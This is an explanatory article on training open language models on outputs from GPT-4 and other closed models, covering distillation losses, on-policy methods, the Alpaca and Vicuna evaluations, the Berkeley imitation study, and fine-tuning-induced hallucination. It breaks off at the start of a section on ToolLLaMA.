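# Training open language models on the outputs of GPT-4 and other frontier models

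## How one model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation is a way of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Since 2023, companies and university groups have used it to improve freely downloadable language models with answers from commercial ones, first OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, and later Anthropic's Claude and newer GPT models. Anyone who can send the teacher questions and save the replies can build a training set without the involvement of the teacher's owner.

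### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning. The resulting model is good at continuing text but does not readily follow instructions, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes of the pretrained GPT-4.

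Researchers often call such a pretrained-only model a base model. In before-and-after comparisons, however, "base" means the student before distillation, even if it had already been trained to chat.

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on a far smaller and more selective set of text. People can write the example answers, but in distillation the teacher model generates them.

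Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. GPT-4 and Claude are closed, so customers use them through an API, which lets a program send text and receive text back. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that such an API hides the training data, the architecture and the next-token probabilities. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers therefore requires access to the student's weights but not the teacher's.

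### From prompts to a tested student

The process starts with choosing prompts, which determine what the student gets examples of. For task-specific distillation, the prompts cover one kind of request. Gudibande and colleagues started from ten factual questions with answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Broad distillation aims to copy everything the teacher can do, so it needs much more varied prompts. For this, the same researchers collected ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online, which required no API calls.

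The next step is to collect the answers. For *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Chi, Wu and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and saved a reply to each from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The saved text can also be a transcript of a model using software tools, or a reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before its answer. OpenAI has sold its own version of this step. Its *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) describes a setting that stores every exchange with a large model so that a developer can later train a smaller OpenAI model on it.

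The trainer then filters the data. Gudibande and colleagues started with about 90,000 shared dialogues and kept roughly 50,000 after removing duplicate queries and non-English conversations. When a program can check the answers, as with code or arithmetic, the trainer can also discard those the teacher got wrong.

Fine-tuning is often the most routine step. Chi and colleagues ran three passes over their data in batches of 256 examples, updating the weights about 2,400 times. They then tested each student on 500 prompts held back from the same collection and on three question sets from other sources. The outside sets matter because a student can improve on prompts like those it trained on without improving on others. OpenAI advises developers to build the test first, so they can use the same one before and after fine-tuning, and to repeat the process if the student falls short.

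### The loss

Fine-tuning needs a number that says how far the student is from the teacher's text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, that number is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce L.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher answers "It is Canberra", counted as three tokens. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

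| Teacher's token | Student's probability before training | Loss | Student's probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole answer | 0.045 | 3.10 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The bottom row gives the product of the probabilities and the sum of the losses, which are equivalent because each loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. About three quarters of the initial loss comes from "Canberra", the token to which the student assigned the lowest probability, and training pushes hardest to raise that probability.

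The sum includes only the teacher's tokens. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which masks the prompt out of the loss, so the student still conditions on the question but isn't trained to predict it. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If the teacher had answered "Sydney", training would have raised the probability of "Sydney" in the same way. The tokens in "It is" also have the same weight as those in the city's name, so much of the training on a long answer goes into phrasing.

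### What text leaves out

Distillation originally trained the student on much more than the teacher's final answers. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks on a large network's full set of output probabilities, which they called soft targets. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, an image classifier may assign a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. The ratio reflects which objects the classifier treats as similar.

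Such small probabilities barely affect the loss, so the method first flattens them. A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. If one class is a thousand times as probable as another at T = 1, it is only ten times as probable at T = 3. Hinton and colleagues trained the small network at the same raised temperature and set T back to 1 for use.

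"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and an ordinary small one made 146. A small network also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to every digit, made 74. In a speech-recognition experiment using 3% of the training data, a model trained on the correct labels alone reached 44.5% accuracy. With soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, against 58.9% for training on the full set. These results show how much information a full distribution can add to each example. They don't measure what an API user loses by seeing only a teacher's sampled text, because the comparison is with correct labels.

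For a language model, the full-distribution loss at each position is −Σₐ q(a) log p(a), where the sum is over every token a in the vocabulary, q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses only the token that appears in the answer. In the Canberra example, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "the" (as in "the city of Canberra") and 0.0001 to "Sydney". The saved text contains only "Canberra", so it doesn't show that "the" would also have been fine and "Sydney" badly wrong.

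Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company that sells model training, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. With enough answers to the same prompt, the frequencies would reproduce the probabilities. Paying for more queries can therefore recover part of what the API hides, though most datasets hold only one answer per prompt, and filtering changes the frequencies. Training on text also works between any two models, whereas matching probabilities directly normally requires a shared vocabulary. But even with more queries of the same kind, the trainer cannot calculate how likely the teacher would have been to write something that the student wrote, because that requires the teacher's probabilities.

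### Mistakes the teacher never made

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue a text unlike any in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. Researchers call training on another model's outputs off-policy, and they call the resulting mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

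When a model learns by copying an expert, its errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn to steer a car in a video game. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's own path, over a task of T steps. In the worst case, one mistake leads to mistakes at every later step. There are T chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to T mistakes, so the expected total can reach about T²ε. For a 100-step task and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 mistakes, against 0.1 if errors did not compound. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, reduces this problem by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and adding those answers to the training data.

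T²ε is an upper bound, and later theory lowered it for some cases. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain copying with the logarithmic loss described above can avoid quadratic growth. Their proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the expert acts with some randomness, the proof also requires, roughly, that mistakes be recoverable. A small open model probably cannot represent GPT-4's behaviour exactly, so one would expect off-policy students to struggle most on long tasks, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

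On-policy distillation carries DAgger's idea over to language models. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores it token by token. Thinking Machines' version charges each token

log p_student − log p_teacher

so a token that both models find equally likely costs nothing. If the student writes "It is Sydney", having given "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.0001, that token costs 8.7. In a real example from the article, a student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought. They did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

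Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that on-policy distillation improved students 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarisation, translation and school arithmetic. Their students were tiny by present standards, with at most 800 million parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a larger student to compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts for ending in the right answer. This 8-billion-parameter student had already trained on teacher text and scored 55.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6 using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 using 1,800 hours. However, the method depends on a teacher that can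 make sense of a student's errors, and Song and Zheng cite evidence that in mathematics a teacher becomes less accurate as the faulty opening it has to continue gets longer.

This method also depends on the teacher's probabilities. Developers who own their teachers have these, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models built this way, mostly with specialised copies of the same model as teachers. Outsiders working from GPT or Claude need a substitute. Chi and colleagues trained a second model to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student when the second model mistook its answers for GPT-5-Chat's. Chen and colleagues did without the second model. They had the student answer each prompt once before training, then trained it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own old one. This matched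 or beat the earlier method in 15 of 16 comparisons and took a tenth of the training time. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in using a second model, which can separate teacher from student well but still give the student's own attempts nearly identical scores, so the student gets little guidance on which was best. Plain fine-tuning on saved text remains the standard way to learn from a closed model.

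### The share of the gap closed

A student's score means little without its starting point and its target. One measure combines the three:

share of the gap closed = (student − base) ÷ (teacher − base)

with all scores from the same test. Say the base scores 40 and the teacher 80. A student at 50 has closed 25% of the gap. A student at 36 has closed −10%: distillation made it worse. A student at 84 has closed 110% and overtaken its teacher. Burns and colleagues use the same arithmetic under the name "performance gap recovered", although in their experiments a weak model teaches a stronger one, so the end points differ.

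The measure breaks down when base and teacher score nearly the same, because it then divides by almost nothing. With a 40-point gap, an error of one point in the student's score shifts the share by 2.5 percentage points. With a 2-point gap, the same error shifts it by 50. Chi and colleagues' results for plain fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's text, with another OpenAI model as the judge, show what can happen:

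| Student and test | Base | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, held-back chat prompts | 46.9 | 49.7 | 51.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, held-back chat prompts | 45.8 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Dolly questions | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.8 | −129% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Vicuna questions | 50.0 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 300% |

The percentage is informative in the first two rows. In the third, it makes a drop of less than one point look like a large loss. In the last row it is meaningless because the base already scored above the teacher, so both differences are negative and a small decline appears as a threefold success. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the equivalent measure as invalid whenever the lower end point exceeds the upper one. The percentage needs nearly as much caution when the teacher scores only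 slightly above the base, and the raw scores must appear beside it. The Vicuna set has 80 questions and its three scores lie within 0.3 points of one another, so they are best read as a tie.

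## Chat models trained on ChatGPT and GPT-4 answers, and the Berkeley test

The Vicuna questions date from the spring of 2023, when three groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's models within a month of one another. Each group reported that its model came close to the OpenAI model that had supplied the answers. All three started from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta had released to researchers that February. LLaMA often failed to follow instructions, so even a little training on good answers visibly improved its responses. In May a group at Berkeley repeated the experiment, tested its models against answer keys as well as human opinion, and reached a much less favorable conclusion.

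### The claims of spring 2023

Stanford researchers released Alpaca on 13 March 2023 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, to produce more of the same kind. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this set took three hours and cost less than $100 in rented computing.

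Alpaca's five student authors compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, on a public set of everyday requests such as writing emails, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With 179 comparisons, chance alone could move the win rate by about seven percentage points either way, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. They also noticed that Alpaca hallucinated, meaning that it stated falsehoods fluently, and it seemed to do so more than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974.

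Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a post by researchers at Berkeley and four other universities, describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 real ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. Training cost around $300.

This time GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers thought chatbots had become too good for the question set used with Alpaca, since people could no longer see much difference between the answers. They picked 80 harder questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play and estimation puzzles, and had GPT-4 compare two chatbots' answers at a time, marking each out of ten. Vicuna's marks totalled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, a ratio of 92%. The post's title claimed "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk led to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

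The 90% compares Vicuna's total score with ChatGPT's, and is not the share of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT that Vicuna closed. GPT-4 gave LLaMA 513 when comparing it with Vicuna, and from that base Vicuna closed (638 − 513) ÷ (693 − 513), or 69%, of the gap. This estimate is rough because a model's score depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna's answers scored 704 next to Alpaca's and 638 next to ChatGPT's. LMSYS also warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was weak at mathematics and might get facts wrong.

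A week later, on 6 April, *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a cleaner experiment. The researchers kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and its 7-billion-parameter base model but had GPT-4 write the answers, so any difference between the new model, LLaMA-GPT4, and Alpaca should come mostly from the change of teacher. Crowd workers compared the two models on 252 instructions. On helpfulness, LLaMA-GPT4 won 54% of the votes and Alpaca 20%. On honesty, which covered whether the answers were true, a tie was the most common verdict, and Alpaca was slightly ahead of LLaMA-GPT4.

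The workers also rated LLaMA-GPT4 about level with GPT-4 on all three criteria, the third being harmlessness. GPT-4's scores for the two models' answers to Vicuna's 80 questions still showed a gap between them. The researchers also tested the models on 9,000 short tasks with reference answers, scoring each model by how much its wording overlapped with the reference. Alpaca beat both LLaMA-GPT4 and GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to add conversational words to simple answers, which lowered its overlap, and LLaMA-GPT4 imitated it closely enough to do the same.

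### The Berkeley experiment

Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether student models like these had gained their teacher's abilities or only its style. They trained models on ChatGPT's answers and separately varied the amount of training text, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the base model. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion.

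The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, combined about 50,000 examples from ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 from a public corpus comparing human and ChatGPT answers, and 10,000 from ChatGPT bots on two Discord servers. Its prompts were varied, and by a standard measure of word overlap the average query was 8% similar to its nearest neighbour, against 61% for a well-known instruction dataset of similar size. The targeted dataset, NQ-Synthetic, consisted of the 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written.

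For the human test, 71 crowd workers compared a student's answer with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and the majority vote decided the result. The researchers left out coding prompts and prompts in other languages because ordinary raters could not check the answers reliably. They also had GPT-4 judge answers to the same prompts, using Vicuna's procedure.

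Besides collecting these opinions, the researchers ran three tests with fixed answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects. Natural Questions covers short facts of the sort found in Wikipedia, such as who sang a particular song. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs that work when run.

Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, and the researchers write that the quality surprised them at first. But the human ratings levelled off quickly as the training data grew, and GPT-4's ratings of the answers were also nearly flat. On every test with fixed answers, the students trained on ShareGPT-Mix matched their base model or scored below it, however much data they had. Larger base models scored steadily higher.

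The researchers attributed this to scale. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and that fine-tuning data a thousandth the size of a pretraining corpus could not make up the difference. For LLaMA the fraction was even smaller, because Meta had trained it on about a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the largest set of ChatGPT text. They thought closing the gap by broad distillation would take a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus, and they did not know whether anyone could build one.

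### What broad and targeted data each achieved

Targeted data worked much better. The conference version of the work, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, extends the comparison to summarising news articles. For that task the targeted students trained on ChatGPT's summaries of up to 200,000 Reddit posts, and the score measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The shares of the gap closed follow from the published scores:

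| Base model | Training data | Natural Questions | Share of gap closed | News summaries | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | | 22.1 | |
| LLaMA-7B | broad | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | targeted | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | | 27.3 | |
| LLaMA-13B | broad | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| LLaMA-13B | targeted | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
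| ChatGPT | | 31 | | 39.9 | |

On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and ChatGPT scored 31, a gap of 11 points. Training on broad data lowered the model's score to 15, widening the gap by 45% ((15 − 20) ÷ 11 = −45%). Training on targeted data raised it to 27, closing 64% of the gap ((27 − 20) ÷ 11 = 64%). Because the gap is so narrow, a one-point error in the model's score shifts the share by nine percentage points, so 64% could easily be 55% or 73%. The contrast between a loss of five points and a gain of seven is more secure, and the smaller model shows the same pattern.

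It is less clear what the targeted students learned. Six thousand invented questions can hold only a small fraction of the facts the test covers, so most of the gain probably came from LLaMA making better use of facts it had already learned in pretraining. Some of the gain may also come from format, since Natural Questions accepts only exact matches and the answers in the targeted examples were a few words long. A student trained on 150 million tokens of chat is more likely to answer in a sentence and be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspected something similar, and attributed the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Their paper is also inconsistent about the prompt for this comparison, which has three worked examples according to the description of the set-up but none according to the table's caption. If there were no examples, the untuned model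 could not have seen the expected format, and training would look more useful than it was.

Broad data did help with news summaries. For the smaller model, it closed 37% of the gap, almost as much as the 40% closed by targeted data. A summary draws its facts from the article in the prompt, so a student model can improve by learning what a good summary looks like, without learning new facts. But broad data brought no improvement on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems and another addition in the 2024 version. Those problems also come with all their facts, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole reason broad distillation failed. Ordinary chat transcripts seem to have done little to improve multi-step calculation.

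Gudibande and colleagues concluded in both versions of their paper that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. Their scores support this over adding more broad data, but not over adding targeted data. On Natural Questions, going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters raised the score by 3 points, while training the smaller model on 6,000 targeted examples raised its score by 5, enough to pass the larger one. They softened the abstract slightly in 2024, acknowledging that distillation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic text, and dropping an earlier remark that closing the gap would take an "unwieldy" amount of data.

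### Why the raters saw near-parity

If the students had learned so little, why did people like their answers so much? Gudibande and colleagues counted several features of style in answers from LLaMA, from the students and from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so they compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first and treated the result as a rough ceiling. The same share-of-the-gap calculation then works for style:

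| Feature of the answer | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share of gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
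| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The students closed between 77% and 100% of the gap in style with ChatGPT but got worse at Natural Questions. They picked up tone fastest. The student trained on 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in the table, already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT. If training makes a model sound as confident as its teacher without making it more accurate, its errors become more convincing.

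In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an early method of training a program by reward. Actor-critic methods add a second component, the critic, which estimates how well the program is doing. ChatGPT and the student both give an overview, a list of differences and a summary, so their answers look equally well organised. ChatGPT correctly describes the critic as an addition. In the student's answer, REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic. Someone who knows the subject would spot this error at once, but a crowd worker who doesn't would have to look it up.

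GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT. The researchers noted that GPT-4 might be a cheap substitute for human raters, but also that it might share their biases. That second possibility weakens both Vicuna's 92%, which also came from GPT-4's judgments, and the finding that LLaMA-GPT4 was about as good as GPT-4, which rested on crowd votes. LMSYS soon broadened its own testing, and by June its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked models by 42,000 anonymous user votes, GPT-4's scores on a new set of multi-turn questions, and MMLU.

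Learning the style still helped the imitation models. LLaMA on its own often failed to carry out the request, while the imitation models stayed on task and produced less toxic text. In spring 2023, people mistakenly treated this improvement as evidence about knowledge, mathematics and code. It was not evidence about other kinds of work either. Alpaca and Vicuna later failed completely at calling software tools, which their chat data did not cover.

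### Does training on unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess?

Another worry was that a better-informed teacher might make the student less truthful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a way to turn those facts into answers. Suppose the training data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars*. The model already has the answer from pretraining, so it learns to report facts it has. Now suppose the data includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, which the model has never come across. The correct answer, *Solo*, isn't connected to anything in the graph, so the model learns to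 produce a plausible title even when it lacks the fact.

Under this argument, training on a true answer can still do harm if the student doesn't already know it. Schulman applied this to Alpaca's training method and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that training a student on an answer it doesn't know can have two effects. The student may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Distillation can also teach a student to decline questions it could answer, because the teacher sometimes declines when it lacks a fact that the student has. Goldberg expected distillation to work well for tasks like summarising, where the model is given the text, and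 badly for questions that rely on memory. The Berkeley scores for Natural Questions, published a month later, and for news summaries, published in 2024, fit that expectation well, but the arithmetic result does not.

Readers raised good objections in the comments on Goldberg's post. One pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where supervised fine-tuning appeared to reduce hallucination compared with the pretrained model. Further reinforcement learning from human ratings, the remedy that Schulman and Goldberg favoured, appeared to increase it. Another reader replied that this increase was small and present only in the largest model. Others asked why the graph of facts should stay fixed, since ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. If fine-tuning stores *Solo* as a new fact, the student has learned something true rather than learned to guess.

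Neither side had a direct experiment to cite until Zorik Gekhman and colleagues ran one in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sorted facts by how reliably a model could already answer questions about them, then varied how many unknown facts went into the fine-tuning data. As the model learned new facts, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could answer before. It also had difficulty learning new facts, and mostly learned to use the ones it already had. These results were good support for Schulman's prediction, but they came from a single model.

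In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it already knew. In the first one or two passes through the data, the smallest model learned the question format and got 93% of the test facts right. Over later passes it also learned about 95% of the unknown facts, and its score on the test facts fell to 78%. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, the score finished at 96%, which showed that the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

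The same researchers tried it on Alpaca's instruction data, which makes the test directly relevant to the student models of 2023. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples. A model judge's preference for its answers rose from 39% to 51%, while its accuracy on facts it was not trained on fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. This loss of accuracy was modest and avoidable. When a penalty kept the model's output probabilities close to those it had produced earlier in training, accuracy rose to 85.2% and the preference score was slightly higher as well.

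Schulman's prediction was right, at least in direction, but an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues counts against his explanation. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of guessing, all unknown facts should do the same harm. The researchers tested this with invented places, some with names that sound like cities, such as Bergadena, and others with meaningless codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about the codes caused almost no errors, even with a million of them. The researchers concluded that the harm comes from new facts overwriting old ones that the network stores in a similar way, not from a learned habit.

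In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, and whether it would respond "I don't know" or make something up. A test that uses only questions the model once answered correctly cannot measure this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews an earlier finding that is closer to Schulman's account: when a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its answer resembles the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data.

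Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, looked at open-ended answers, where guessing can show up. They took 3,468 conversations that volunteers had written and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on several versions of them. For the strictest version they broke each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim. They put every question to the base model twice. A claim stayed in the training data only if at least two of the five questions drew out a matching answer and no more than two drew out a contradiction. Another model then rewrote the answer without the claims that had failed, and replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. They asked each resulting student for biographies of 500 people:

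| Training answers | Refusals | Claims that checked out | Share of claims that checked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Written by the base model itself | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claims with low model confidence removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

With the original answers, the student attempted almost every biography, and nearly two thirds of its claims failed the check, as Schulman had predicted. Removing everything the base model could not recall cut the number of false claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of true ones, because the student now refused half the requests. Becker and colleagues describe this as a more cautious policy, not better knowledge. Some of the caution may come from the refusals that the rewriting put into the training data. Refusals do not explain the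 result in the third row, where the student refused no more than before and made about as many true claims but markedly fewer false ones. Training on the base model's own answers, shown in the second row, did not help, since those answers contained its own errors.

The training answers in this experiment came from people, so the problem can arise without distillation, whenever the answers contain more than the student knows. Distillation from a much stronger model makes that likely, because the teacher can fill any answer with specifics. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues' crowd workers judged LLaMA-GPT4 more helpful than Alpaca but no more honest, though so many votes were ties that the evidence is weak.

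### Stronger base models

The Berkeley student models are now small and old, and Gudibande and colleagues named several weaknesses in the experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had been trained on. If its training data included test questions, its scores were too high and the gap between it and the student models looked wider than it was. The student models were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers thought that using ChatGPT to provide feedback, or choosing better prompts, might improve the results. They also used model size as a proxy for the quality of the base model. Their smallest model, GPT-2, came from an earlier generation than LLaMA, so the gains with size partly reflect better pretraining.

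The finding about raters does not depend on LLaMA, because it concerns what people notice in a short comparison. Unfamiliar facts are no easier to check in a newer student model's answers. If anything, a more capable student makes fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have fewer errors to notice.

The advantage of targeted data has also held up on models newer than the Berkeley bases. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 examples of a single task, using either GPT-4's answers or human-written answers to the same questions. On school arithmetic, where broad ChatGPT data had not improved LLaMA, Mistral scored 60% after training on GPT-4's solutions and 43% after training on the human ones. Training on GPT-4's answers also gave better results on the trained task in the other nine model-dataset pairings, though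 some of the margins were tiny.

Even before training on either set of answers, GPT-4's wording was much more predictable to the student model than the human wording, and Ren and colleagues argue that this familiarity makes it easier to learn from. Having GPT-4 expand the human solutions into more detailed steps improved the student less than letting GPT-4 answer in its own way. Training on GPT-4's answers also usually did less harm to the student's other skills. After training on common-sense questions, Mistral scored 46% on arithmetic with GPT-4's answers and 26% with the human ones. The study does not report scores for GPT-4 or for the students before training, so it cannot show how much of the gap between them the training closed.

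Fine-tuning can teach a student model many new facts, but it is slow and needs some protection for what the student already knows. Kaplan and colleagues' models learned thousands of new facts over many passes through their data, but forgot old ones. The Berkeley student models were trained on their data for only one pass. Because interference between facts set in only after the first pass or two, the Berkeley models' losses on Natural Questions may have had more to do with chat style than with interference. This is a guess, since the training settings differed.

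The most dated premise of the Berkeley argument is that open base models are far too weak, which was a claim about LLaMA. The argument also implies that distillation should work better as the base model improves. The Berkeley paper says that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy a rival's persona and behaviour. Some evidence suggests that the base model is now less of an obstacle. When Becker and colleagues checked the factual claims in their chat data, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, less than a third the size of the larger LLaMA, could already recall 79% of them. However, the data came from ordinary conversations, and the same model did badly on biographies of less famous people. A student model like this has to guess less in everyday chat, but nearly as much as before in specialised subjects.

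None of these later studies repeats the central Berkeley comparison on a base model from 2025 or 2026. That comparison used broad and targeted data from one closed teacher model and tests with fixed answers. Chi and colleagues' student models are the closest to a modern Vicuna, but another OpenAI model graded their answers. In 2023, scores of this kind rose while accuracy on Natural Questions fell.

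## ToolLLaMA and learning to call software tools

Some requests depend on information that isn't in any language model's weights, such as tomorrow's weather or today's exchange rate. A model can handle these by calling other software. In July 2023, a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to teach this skill to a small open model by training it on records of ChatGPT calling software tools. The resulting model, ToolLLaMA, appeared to match ChatGPT, but in later tests it scored only about three quarters as high.

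### What a tool call involves

Many services besides language models have an API. A weather service's API might take a city and a date and return a forecast. An API call is a single request to such a service, made up of the name of the function and its parameters, which are the values the function needs.

The model writes a call as text, and the software around it sends the request to the service and adds the response to the text that the model reads next. The model has to choose a suitable tool from the documentation, fill in the parameters in the right format, read the result and decide whether to make another call or answer the user. The result may be an error message, and a bad early choice can spoil every later step.

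### How ChatGPT produced the training data

For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) took their tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer access to online services. They collected 10,853 tools and removed those that failed, responded slowly or returned useless output. This left 3,451 tools, each of which can bundle several APIs, for a total of 16,464 APIs.

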